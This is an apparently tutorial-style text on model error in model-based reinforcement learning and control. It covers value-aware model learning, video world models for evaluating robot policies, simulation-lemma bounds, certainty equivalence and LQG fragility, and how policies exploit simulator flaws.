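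They then deliberately tried to make a model perform worse. They started with a cart-pole model that achieved a reward of 176, close to an expert's 179 or more, and used a search algorithm to adjust only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. They set the algorithm to lower the reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood dropped. It found a model that achieved a reward of 98 over five trials, with a slightly higher likelihood than the original. The two models led to similar planned actions except for a peak at time step 25, where a small change to the parameters altered the outcome.

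A model can score well on likelihood and still lead to poor control, because likelihood is averaged over the data, while control can depend on a few states. Suppose a held-out set from a pole-balancing task has 10,000 transitions, of which 20 show the pole about to tip over. Shifting the model's prediction by three standard deviations in those 20 cases lowers the log-likelihood by $3^2/2 = 4.5$ each, or 90 in total. The model can offset this by gaining a little over 0.009 on each of the other 9,980 transitions. The total likelihood is then as good as before, but the planner pushes the wrong way when the pole could still be saved.

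The attack shows that such models exist close to good ones, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them, because it was a deliberate search from a single starting model. Ordinary planning does tend to exploit some model errors, though, because it favours actions that those errors make look good.

A model with large errors can still produce an excellent policy if the errors are in states that the policy never visits, as Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mismatched No More*. A model can also have a poor likelihood because it ignores something irrelevant. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) give the example of a robot in a room where a television shows static. A model that leaves out the static predicts the camera image badly but gives every policy the right score.

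### Training a model for the decisions it will serve

If accuracy matters more in some states than in others, the training objective can give those states more weight. Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to transitions close to an expert's path, which helped on cart-pole when there was little data. But they needed to know the best path in advance, and models trained only on points very near it did worse, because the controller sometimes strayed from the path into states where the model was inaccurate.

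*Value-aware* learning chooses the weights by asking how much an error changes the expected return. Let $V(s')$ be the return that a policy can expect from state $s'$ onwards. For each state and action, the model $\hat f$ is penalised not for the distance between its predicted state and the real one but for

$$\left|\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim f^*}\!\left[V(s')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat f}\!\left[V(s')\right]\;\right|,$$

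where $f^*$ is the plant. An error of one centimetre in a car's position hardly counts on an empty road, but it counts for a lot beside a wall. The static on the television doesn't count at all.

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers proposing remedies for objective mismatch and sorted them into four families. The most common was value-equivalence, which includes value-aware learning. Distribution correction reweights data from an outdated policy, or from the model instead of the real system. Control-as-inference derives the objectives of the model and the policy from one probabilistic problem. Differentiable planning runs the planner inside the training loop, so the reward can adjust the model directly. Lambert and colleagues had found that methods that pass the reward back to the model were hard to scale to complex systems.

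A useful model can be far from accurate, as the joint objective of Eysenbach and colleagues shows. They treat the return as proportional to the probability that a run solves the task, and train the model and the policy to maximise the same quantity. In a stochastic environment, the best model under this objective generates each run with a probability proportional to its true probability times its return. If two runs are equally likely on the plant and return 1 and 3, the model generates the second three times as often as the first. This optimism can help the policy explore. To stop the policy from relying on it, the method adds a reward term that penalises transitions that are more likely in the model than on the plant.

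A value-aware model has a weakness, because the values usually belong to a particular policy, and the policy changes during training. Dann and colleagues therefore train the model against the policy that would expose it most:

$$\min_{\hat f}\;\max_{\pi}\;\left|J(\pi, r, f^*) - J(\pi, r, \hat f)\right|.$$

Trying every policy is impossible, so the search for the model's errors becomes another learning problem. A data-collecting policy runs on the plant and earns reward wherever the model predicts the next step poorly. The model then trains on the data this policy collects, and the cycle repeats.

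In one example, a simulated agent has to cross a plane from left to right through a small gap in a wall. A strong wind pushes the agent downwards in front of the gap and inside it. A random policy collects the first data and rarely samples the windy passage well, although every successful route goes through it. The error estimate correctly identified the wall and the passage, the next rounds collected data there, and the final model reproduced the wind.

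On five standard control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in the sensitive regions, such as those with foot contacts or joint limits, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum task, the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081. These comparisons favor the new method because the standard model was trained only on the initial data, which the researchers had deliberately biased away from the sensitive regions. In a fairer test, they gave both methods a million steps in the environment, then trained new policies entirely in the resulting models. Policies trained in the new method's models came close to the best possible return on all four tasks tested, while those trained in the standard method's models failed on three. The methods still differed in both data collection and training loss, so the test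 doesn't show which change helped. The "real" environments were also simulators.

A decision-aware model may not work for a new task. Dann and colleagues note that a model which reproduces whole trajectories works for any reward, whereas one that only predicts the best achievable return correctly may be arbitrarily wrong about every other option. Value-aware learning lies in between. For a cart that has to return to its mark, being at rest 10 cm to the left is as bad as being at rest 10 cm to the right, so a model that mixes up the two sides has a value-aware loss of zero. If the task changes to parking 10 cm to the right of the mark, that model is useless. A model trained this way also inherits flaws in the objective. If the reward for a car leaves out comfort, training doesn't penalize the model for failing to predict jolts, and engineers can't use it to discover that the ride is rough.

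### Video models as robot simulators

The largest learned models of physical systems now generate video. An engineer gives such a model a camera image and the robot's next movements, and it generates the images that should follow. The robot's control policy uses those images to compute the next movements, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. A person or a vision-language model then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. This method needs no equations and no hand-built scene, so since 2025 researchers have been testing whether it could replace some trials on real robots.

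Researchers mostly use two measures to compare a model's predicted success rates for several policies with the real ones. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, explains both. The Pearson correlation $r$ is 1 if the predicted rates lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the real ones. The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures misranking. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success rate between that policy and any other that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. An MMRV of 0.22 means that these largest differences average 22 percentage points.

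Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot and checked it against more than 1,600 real trials. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared an open video model, Ctrl-World, with its own physics simulator, which uses scanned copies of real scenes. Jeon and colleagues compared their model with RoboArena, a public leaderboard of real trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) took six policies from the same leaderboard. *PrimeSim* (2026) used a conventional simulator, LIBERO, as its reference instead of real trials.

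| Study | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | One policy with new objects, backgrounds and distractions | $r = 0.86$, MMRV 0.06 |
| Jain and colleagues, video model | Several policies in six real scenes | MMRV 0.22 |
| Jain and colleagues, physics simulator | The same scenes | $r = 0.9$ on average, 0.81 at worst |
| Jeon and colleagues | Eight policies on the leaderboard | $r = 0.989$ |
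| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six policies, 90 sessions each | $r = 0.983$, MMRV 0.002 |
| *PrimeSim* | Eight policies in a conventional simulator | $r = 0.99$ |

The 2026 results are much better than those for Ctrl-World, which often made objects change or vanish when the robot touched them. The studies used different robots, tasks and judges, so comparing the rows gives only a rough measure of progress. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the model also received the policy's whole sequence of actions at the start, so a wrong image couldn't cause the policy to choose wrong actions.

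A high correlation doesn't mean that the model predicts individual trials well. In *WorldLine* (2026), the best model predicted success or failure correctly for only 74% of single runs. Suppose a model is right 74% of the time for successes and failures alike. A policy with a real success rate of $p$ then gets a predicted rate of

$$0.74\,p + 0.26\,(1-p) = 0.26 + 0.48\,p.$$

A model can rank policies correctly even when a quarter of its individual predictions are wrong. Policies that really succeed 40% and 80% of the time score 45% and 64% in such a model, which shrinks the gap between them by about half. With enough runs, the predicted and real success rates still correlate perfectly. A high correlation can also hide errors on the strongest policies. *PrimeSim* reports that another video model had a correlation of 0.91 but underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 percentage points,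 so it would be a poor guide for choosing between good controllers.

The calculation assumes that the model makes the same kinds of mistakes for every policy. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits an artefact. Training a policy inside the model encourages this behaviour, but most of the policies in these tests had learned from real robot data. The agreement figures are therefore stronger evidence for using video models to compare existing policies than for using them to train new ones. However, *World-Gymnast* did train policies in a learned model, with good results on real robots.

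Long tasks are harder to model because small errors compound. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed generated videos for 40 seconds and found that models which looked convincing at first could fail to keep viewpoints and objects consistent. They also used 324,000 generated segments to compare automatic quality scores with human judgements of whether the videos matched real outcomes. The score for background steadiness correlated at −0.45 with those judgements. A video in which nothing moves can score well on steadiness while ignoring the robot's actions.

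The predicted success rates can be wrong in either direction. The Veo model's were too low, while *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in its model than in reality. Visual glitches can make a model too pessimistic. If an object disappears from the robot's grip, a judge may count the run as the policy's failure. Training data full of successes can make a model too optimistic. In one test from *MiraBench* (2026), the prompt described a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the video model generated a successful lift.

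Xu and colleagues measured this optimism on a real robot arm by altering successful movements until they failed. A model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations predicted something closer to success for 27 of 30 failing movements. The researchers then trained models on altered movements and their real outcomes, both successes and failures. One of these models made the same mistake 10 times out of 30, and another 12 times.

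How well the model separated successful actions from failing ones depended much on the kind of failure in its training data. In simulation, Xu and colleagues trained the model on either altered versions of successful movements or an equal number of failures from a policy's own attempts. With the altered movements, the model valued successful actions 0.124 higher than failing ones on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the policy's own failures, the difference was only 0.014. Making the model less optimistic didn't always improve it. On one set of long tasks, the repaired model misclassified only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it misclassified 99.4% of successes as failures.

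## How much performance does an error in the objective or the model cost?

A model that is wrong 1% of the time may be good enough to train a controller, or it may be nearly useless. The performance loss ranges from almost none to almost total in theorems that quantify it, depending on the assumptions about the plant.

### The simulation lemma

The most general answer is the *simulation lemma*, which bounds the difference between a policy's return in a model and its return on the plant. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) traces the lemma to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh.

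Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $V(s)$ and $\hat V(s)$ be a policy's expected returns from state $s$ on the plant and in the model. Suppose the model's reward is off by at most $\varepsilon$ in any step, and its transition probabilities by at most $\delta$ in *total variation*, meaning that at most a fraction $\delta$ of the probability is on the wrong next states. Those states can be anywhere, so with $\delta = 0.01$ the model may predict a disaster once in 100 steps where the plant would keep running normally.

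On the plant and in the model alike, the value of a state is the reward now plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = (r - \hat r) + \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{f^*}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat f}[V(s')]\right) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat f}\left[V(s') - \hat V(s')\right].$$

The reward error $r - \hat r$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The middle term comes from predicting the wrong next state. It moves at most $\delta$ of the probability between states whose values differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible return. The last term is the same gap again, one step later. If $\Delta$ is the largest gap over all states, then

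$$\Delta \le \varepsilon + \frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a perfect reward and a 1% transition error, the lemma's limit is 99. No policy can earn more than 100, so this limit rules out almost nothing. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 raises the limit to 9,990, about ten times the largest possible return.

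Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found where the classic proof gives too much away. It lets another 1% of the probability go wrong at every step, so after 100 steps more than all of it has gone wrong. But a run that has already left the true path can't leave it again. After $t$ steps, the model and the plant still share at least $(1-\delta)^t$ of the probability. Even if the model earns nothing on the rest, the gap is at most

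$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

For the same example, this formula gives $100 - 1/0.0199 \approx 49.75$, about half the classic figure. The two formulas nearly agree for small errors. At $\delta = 0.001$, this one gives 9.0 and the classic one gives 9.9.

Lobel and Parr give a case that reaches the new bound, so it can't be improved without further assumptions. For example, a robot might earn 1 point for every step it stays standing. On the real system it never falls, so it earns 100. In the model it has a 1% chance of falling at each step and never gets up, so it earns about 50.

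An engineer cares more about regret, which includes the model's error at the ideal policy and its error at the learned policy. Each can be as large as $\Delta$, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 99.5 points out of 100. Dann and colleagues argue that because such bounds are tight, sharper analysis of the same quantities won't help, and we should change how models learn instead. They are right about arbitrary plants, but sharper analysis helps a great deal when the plant has more structure.

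### Why reward errors look cheap

Reward errors look harmless under the same formula. If the reward is off by at most 0.01 in every step and the model is perfect, a policy's value shifts by at most $0.01/(1-0.99) = 1$ point out of 100. Luo and colleagues conclude that reward error is not severe compared with model error. A wrong reward in one step doesn't move the plant, so it doesn't affect later steps, while a wrong transition can make all the later steps wrong too.

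The comparison depends on the reward being nearly right everywhere, but rewards that people write tend to be right in ordinary situations and badly wrong in a few. Suppose a driving reward is exact except when the car stands still on the ramp, where it is one point too high. If ordinary driving spends 1% of its time there, the average error is 0.01. A policy that parks on the ramp collects the extra point at every step, for a total error of 100. The lemma covers this case because its $\varepsilon$ is the worst error in any state, which is 1 here, but the resulting bound of 100 is too loose to rule anything out.

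Errors that vary randomly from one reading to the next do much less harm than systematic ones. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) study REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, for policies trained entirely on a learned model and a learned reward. They prove that reward noise with an average of zero leaves the gradient correct on average, and that the scatter it adds shrinks as the learner averages over more runs. A systematic bias in the reward generally biases the gradient too, and averaging over more runs does not remove it. With a fixed budget, many cheap, noisy ratings can therefore be better than a few accurate ones, unless the cheap ratings are all biased in the same direction.

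The model's $\delta$ is also a worst case over every state and action, which engineers cannot measure. Luo and colleagues give a second version of the lemma that uses the model's average error on the training data. This version adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Both terms carry the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for $\gamma = 0.99$. At that value, if both policies add the same random exploration noise to their actions, the policy term alone reaches 100 once their average actions differ by about 0.5% of the noise's standard deviation. Luo and colleagues say this compounding of errors is why some methods run a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time.

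### A millimetre can count as a total error

Total variation is an awkward measure of model error for machines because it depends on the noise in the motion as well as on how far off the prediction is. Suppose a model predicts the cart's next position 1 mm too far to the right. If random bumps scatter the real position with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the error in total variation is 0.4%. If the standard deviation is only 0.1 mm, the same 1 mm error gives a total variation of almost 100%, because the predicted and real distributions hardly overlap.

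Timor and colleagues measure the model's error as a distance instead. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ be the largest distance between the predicted and the real next state, and $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ the largest reward error. Let $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ say how much the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change per unit change in their inputs. Then

$$\left|J(\pi, r, f^*) - J(\pi, \hat r, \hat f)\right| \le \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\right)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}},$$

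provided that $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi) < 1$. They checked the bound on 525 test problems, and it held on all of them. It was usually very loose, with a median overestimate of 29 times on linear problems with quadratic costs and 286 times on synthetic ones. In the worst cases, though, the real gap came to 99.9% of the bound.

This condition excludes most feedback controllers. A cart that starts a centimetre off is still a centimetre off at the next step, so $L_f$ is at least 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy may then change its action by only about 0.01 units per unit of state, which is almost no feedback. In the formula, the policy's reaction adds to the growth of an error, but on a real cart it mostly reduces the error. If the cart ends up a millimetre further along than the model predicted, the controller measures this and pushes it back.

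### Linear control with an estimated model

Control engineers use the term *certainty equivalence* for planning with a fitted model as if it were exact. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that this approach is nearly optimal for LQR when the model error is small enough, because the extra cost then grows only with the square of that error.

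One state is enough to see this. Let

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad a = 1.1,$$

where the noise $w_t$ has variance 1, and let the cost be the long-run average of $x^2 + u^2$. Without control, any deviation grows by 10% per step. The LQR equations reduce to

$$P^2 - a^2P - 1 = 0, \qquad u = -kx, \qquad k = \frac{aP}{1+P},$$

where $P$ is the lowest possible average cost. For $a = 1.1$ this gives $P = 1.774$ and $k = 0.703$. An engineer who works with an estimate $\hat a$ gets a different gain $\hat k$, and the real plant then costs $(1+\hat k^2)/\left(1-(1.1-\hat k)^2\right)$ on average.

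| Estimate of $a$ | Gain | Deviation left after one step | Cost predicted by the model | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (correct) | 0.703 | 40% | 1.774 | 1.774 |
| 1.2 | 0.794 | 31% | 1.952 | 1.799 |
| 1.3 | 0.888 | 21% | 2.154 | 1.873 |
| 0.5 | 0.266 | 83% | 1.133 | 3.525 |
| 0.2 | 0.101 | 99.9% | 1.020 | 505 |
| 0.19 | 0.096 | 100.4% | 1.018 | Grows without limit |

Doubling the model error from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the loss from 0.025 to 0.099, about four times as much. The error in the gain is roughly proportional to the model error, and the real cost as a function of the gain is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the gain raises the real cost roughly in proportion to the square of that error.

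With the estimate of 1.2, the model overstates the cost of the learned controller by 0.154 and that of the ideal controller by 0.210. These errors mostly cancel when the two controllers are compared, so the model still ranks controllers almost correctly. The learned controller's true cost is only 0.025 higher than the ideal controller's, a sixth of the error in its own predicted cost. The simulation lemma can't show that the loss is this small, because it adds the two errors together.

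The model at the bottom of the table, with $a = 0.19$, describes a plant that settles almost by itself, so the controller hardly pushes and the real plant's state grows without bound. An estimate of 2.45 also fails, because the controller pushes so hard that each correction overshoots by more than the last. The squared-error rule doesn't show where these limits are. The theorem of Mania and colleagues is a reliable guide to how the loss shrinks, but not to how large it is. For this plant, their explicit bound multiplies the squared error by about 21 million and by a further constant that they leave unspecified, while the true factor is about 2.5.

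Estimation error typically falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of samples. The loss from certainty equivalence scales with the square of that error, so it falls in proportion to $1/N$. Mania and colleagues compare this result with a method from *robust control*, in which the engineer designs one controller to stabilise every plant that the data haven't ruled out. The robust method's guarantee holds for much larger model errors, but its loss shrinks only in proportion to the error itself. In their survey *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) recommend robust control when only a coarse model is available. They add that nobody knows whether the slower rate is inherent to robustness or due to a weakness in the proofs. With an accurate model, they report, no strategy beats certainty equivalence by more than a constant factor.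 The choice of algorithm still matters even when model errors do little harm. In a simplified version of LQR with no penalty on effort, REINFORCE needed more data than certainty equivalence, by a factor that grows with the dimension of the problem.

### When the sensors don't show the whole state

LQR assumes that the controller measures every state variable. If it does, a continuous-time LQR loop stays stable as long as the actuator delivers at least half the assumed force, with no upper limit.

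Most machines measure less than that. If the plant is linear and the noise is Gaussian, the best controller runs a *Kalman filter*, which estimates the state from the measurements and a model, and applies the LQR gain to the estimate. Control engineers call this *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) control. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed with a small counterexample that its safety margin can be as thin as one likes. The plant is

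$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + m\,u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

The controller sees only $y$, a noisy reading of the first state. The disturbance $w$ has intensity $\sigma$, the sensor noise $v$ has intensity 1, and the cost is the average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$. The number $m$ is the actuator's gain, which the designer takes to be exactly 1. The optimal controller is $u = -f(\hat x_1 + \hat x_2)$, where the hats mark estimates. The filter corrects both estimates by $d$ times the difference between the measured and the predicted $y$. The two gains are

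$$f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

The loop can be stable only if $1 + (1-m)df$ is positive, so it is not stable once the real gain $m$ exceeds the assumed gain of 1 by $1/(df)$ or more.

| $q$ | Fatal increase in gain if $\sigma = q$ | Fatal increase in gain if $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 0.67% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.70% |

The last column changes only the objective. A designer who raises $q$ from 1 to 1,000 to put more weight on keeping the plant on target needs an actuator model eight times as accurate. Even with $q$ and $\sigma$ close to zero, an actuator gain 6.25% higher than modeled makes the system unstable.

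The weak point is the filter, which predicts the effect of each action using the assumed gain. If the actuator's true gain is higher, the filter's estimate of the plant's state has an error that varies with the controller's own actions. Large values of $f$ and $d$ make the loop react more strongly to this error.

How fragile the loop is depends heavily on what the designer assumes about the noise. Doyle's disturbance acts on both states at once, which is unusual. If the designer instead assumes that it enters only through the actuator, the loop at $q = \sigma = 1$ still fails when the gain is 8% too high. But raising the assumed $\sigma$ now makes the loop more robust, whereas in Doyle's version it only makes it more fragile. At $\sigma = 10^6$, the loop stays stable until the gain is six times its assumed value, and still higher settings restore nearly the whole LQR margin. The filter then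 relies on the sensor more than on the model, which lets more sensor noise through to the actuator. A PID controller, the standard industrial type, which reacts to the error, its running total and its rate of change, can also tolerate gain errors far better than the optimal controller. With one ordinary tuning, it keeps the same plant stable for any gain above a third of the assumed value.

### Learning inherits the fragility

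In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) tested whether modelling errors can affect a learner that never uses a model. They used a version of Doyle's plant with ten control steps per second and $q = \sigma = 1{,}000$, and searched over policies with four parameters by gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points. The policies had no built-in knowledge of the plant, but they computed the gradients exactly from the plant's equations to avoid running many simulations.

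The best learned policy performed about 8% worse than the optimal controller. Its loop fails if the actuator's gain rises by 1.1% or falls by 3.7%, compared with 0.07% and 2% for the optimal controller. The learned policy is slightly less fragile only because it is slightly worse at the task. The optimal solution to this problem is itself fragile, so any algorithm that gets close to the optimum will tend to produce a fragile controller. Venkataraman and Seiler point out that a policy trained on hardware can still fail, because the plant may change a little over time, or a company may copy the policy to other robots of the same type that differ within manufacturing tolerances.

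In the second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, a policy's reward was a poor guide to how large an increase in gain it could tolerate. Across 25 training runs, the policies scored 4% to 18% worse than the optimum on the objective, but the increase in gain under which they were guaranteed to remain stable ranged from 1.3% to 31%.

Two obvious remedies, adding more random disturbance during training and penalizing the state more heavily, reduced the margin in Doyle's example. Multiplying each action by a random factor during training, which imitates an error in the model itself, increased the margin. Both the margin and the cost grew with the size of the random factor.

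### The objective sets the accuracy that the model needs

A more demanding objective leaves less room for error in Doyle's example, but not in every case. Multiplying the effort penalty by 100 for the earlier one-state plant makes the optimal controller much gentler, though it still stabilizes the plant when designed with the true $a = 1.1$. With an estimate of 1.0, the gain drops to 0.095, which is too low to stabilize the plant. Under the original weights, the same estimate raised the cost by 1.5%. An unstable plant needs a minimum amount of feedback, and a heavier penalty on effort moves the optimal gain closer to that minimum.

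For the cart on its track, the danger is in the other direction. How slow a motor its controller can tolerate depends on the objective. With no penalty on velocity, the limit on the motor's time constant is $\sqrt2\,(r/q_p)^{1/4}$ seconds, which is 0.14 seconds under Bryson's weights. If the designer asks for ten times the precision and so multiplies $q_p$ by 100, the limit drops to 0.045 seconds. Leaving a 0.1-second lag out of the simulator, which was harmless under the original weights, then makes the controller fail.

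Demanding objectives tend to expose model errors about delays and about anything the controller has to infer, while gentle ones expose errors about how unstable the plant is. A simulator that was accurate enough for one reward may therefore not be accurate enough for another. This makes it harder to tell whether the objective or the model is the bottleneck, because a failure on hardware after a change of reward can look like the result of a bad objective when the cause is an old error in the model.

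### Nonlinear plants

Most learned controllers run nonlinear plants, for which the LQR formulas don't hold. Several results from 2026 show how much of the LQR analysis still applies to nonlinear plants.

Lin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Nonlinear Optimal Control*, give a threshold for stability. They assume that the error in the model's predicted rate of change is at most $c_1\lVert x\rVert + c_2\lVert u\rVert$, and that the cost per unit of time is at least $\alpha_1\lVert x\rVert^2 + \alpha_2\lVert u\rVert^2$. The controller that is optimal for the model also stabilises the plant if

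$$c_1L + \frac{c_2^2L^2}{4\alpha_2} < \alpha_1,$$

where $L$ measures how steeply the predicted remaining cost rises with distance from the target. If the model were exact, the remaining cost would fall steadily along every run. The condition ensures that the model's errors can't push it up faster than it falls.

The threshold is conservative. For the linear plant $\dot x = x + u$ with unit weights, it guarantees stability only if the true growth rate is within 0.21 of the assumed value of 1, but the controller keeps the plant stable until the true rate is 1.41 too high. The assumption also requires the error to vanish at the target, so it doesn't cover a track with an unnoticed slope. Lin and colleagues also bound the extra cost, but they measure it as the gap between the real cost and the model's predicted cost. In the one-state example that gap was six times the regret, so a large bound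 doesn't necessarily mean a bad controller.

Other work lets the model improve while the controller runs. Kohler (2026), in *Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems*, combines certainty equivalence with model predictive control (MPC), which makes a new short-term plan at every step. After each step, the controller corrects its estimates of the model's unknown parameters, which must enter the equations linearly. If the plant is stable without control, the initial estimates can be arbitrarily far off within a known range, and their error adds only a limited amount to the total tracking error. For other plants, the guarantee covers only small errors. An unstable plant with a limited actuator can reach a state from which it can't be brought back before the controller has learned enough. For example, if the actuator of the plant with $a = 1.1$ can push with at most 1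 unit, no controller can bring the plant back once $x$ exceeds 10.

Errors in estimating the state also reduce performance. Certainty equivalence can also mean treating an estimated state as the true one, which is optimal for LQG problems but not in general. In *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) derive upper bounds on the resulting performance loss for nonlinear systems with smooth dynamics and costs.

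*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Li, 2026) covers a wide class of nonlinear models, including common neural networks. At each step, the controller refits the model to all past data by least squares, then picks the action that should put the next output on target. Under conditions that include a known, bounded range for the model's parameters, the average squared tracking error falls to the variance of the noise, the lowest level any controller can reach, even if the parameter estimates never become correct. If the plant also has small effects that no parameter setting can reproduce, the loop stays stable but has a leftover error whose size depends on those effects.

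Li also gives an example of what can go wrong without the bounded range. The model has one adjustable number $\theta$, which sets the position of a narrow dip along the range of outputs. The real dip is at zero, and the output starts at 1. At every step, the fitting procedure puts the dip at the plant's current output. No earlier measurement lies near that spot, so the model fits all the data perfectly. The controller then pushes to cancel a dip that isn't there, which doubles the output. The output grows as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, while the fitting error stays at zero.

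## How can a controller trained in a wrong simulator work on hardware?

Training picks the policy with the highest simulated return, so it favours policies whose return the simulator overestimates. In an earlier example, picking the highest of several noisy estimates favoured worthless actions for the same reason. *Model exploitation* means scoring well in a model through behaviour that works only because the model is wrong.

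Suppose the true scores of many candidate controllers average 50, with a standard deviation of 3. The simulator adds an independent error to each, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 4, so the simulated scores have a standard deviation of 5. The designer picks the controller with the highest simulated score. On average, this happens:

| Candidates | Winner's simulated score | Winner's true score | Best true score available |
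|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62.5 | 54.5 | 57.5 |
| 10,000 | 69.3 | 56.9 | 61.6 |

The errors average zero over all candidates, but not for the winner. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this *simulation optimisation bias* and shows that it is never negative. In this example, a wider search still raises the real score by 2.4 points, but it raises the forecast by about 7.

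A wider search can also select a worse controller. Suppose one controller in 1,000 triggers a software fault that adds 50 points to its simulated score. With 100 candidates, there is only a 10% chance that any of them triggers it. With 10,000, about ten do, and one of those almost certainly gets the highest simulated score, near 108, with a true score near 53. That controller is slightly worse than the one the narrower search selects, and much worse if the behaviour that triggers the fault is dangerous on hardware.

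### The fish that fluttered

In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a soft robotic fish whose single motor swings its tail. Their simulator computes thrust from the tail's current speed and leaves out the wake. A tail that swings with amplitude $A$ at frequency $f$ reaches a speed of $v = 2\pi f A$, and the simulated thrust is proportional to $v^2$. A 20-degree swing once a second therefore gives the same simulated thrust as a 2-degree swing ten times a second.

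Real fish get their thrust from the vortices that a large stroke sheds. The team had calibrated the simulator mostly on strokes below 4 Hz, but when the policy controlled the motor directly, it learned to flutter the tail. Only 44% of the power in the tail's velocity was below 4 Hz, compared with 92% in the calibration runs. Limiting the motor's speed didn't help, because the policy made smaller, faster strokes to reach the same speed.

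Maloney and colleagues solved this by restricting the actions. Their final policy sets the amplitude, frequency and offset of a rhythmic stroke, and the software caps the frequency to prevent fluttering. They moved the policy from the simulator to an outdoor pool without retraining. Although the simulated motor was nothing like the real one, the policy came within 5 cm of the target in 11 of 22 undisturbed trials and in 5 of 8 trials with disturbances such as a prod from a stick.

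This remedy takes little effort, but it works only if the permitted range includes good behaviour. The fish missed all four targets that lay to its side and slightly behind, because it couldn't turn tightly enough. The team never ran the fluttering policy on the real fish, so nobody knows how badly it would have swum.

Simulator faults can also lower a policy's score. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a simulation in which a robot had already put a can in a basket when the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in one physics step. No part of the robot was touching the can, but the benchmark recorded a failure. A learner rewarded for throwing things far could exploit the same fault.

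### Calibrating the simulator

The most direct remedy is a more accurate simulator. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, hang a legged robot in the air, swing all its joints at a rising frequency for 20 to 60 seconds, and record the motion. They replay the same commands in 4,096 simulations with different settings and use an evolutionary search to find the settings that best reproduce the recording. A robot with 12 joints has 49 settings: inertia, damping, friction and a position offset for each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot. The search takes 10 to 24 hours.

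Engineers fit only a few simulator settings because the recorded motion can't determine all of them. For example, if a joint has no friction, multiplying its inertia, its damping and its motor controller's gains by the same factor leaves the motion unchanged, so the engineers must know the gains beforehand.

Fitting can also distort one setting to make up for a fault elsewhere. Early in their work, Maloney and colleagues found that some combinations of body masses and fluid coefficients made the simulated fish swim backwards with a stroke that should have driven it forwards. They removed the error by taking the masses from the design drawings instead of fitting them.

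With their calibrated simulator, Bjelonic and colleagues trained walking policies without randomising the robot's own dynamics. They still varied the terrain and ground friction, which can't be estimated from a robot hanging in the air. The four-legged ANYmal then needed 32% less energy to travel a given distance than with earlier methods. This saving can't be attributed to calibration alone, because the reward was also new and included a physical model of the motors' energy losses.

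The two changes are connected, though. Bjelonic and colleagues report that engineers with an inaccurate simulator often keep adjusting the reward to fix faults they see on the robot. Walking policies often have more than ten reward terms, but four were enough with a calibrated simulator. Some of the work on objectives may therefore be compensating for bad models.

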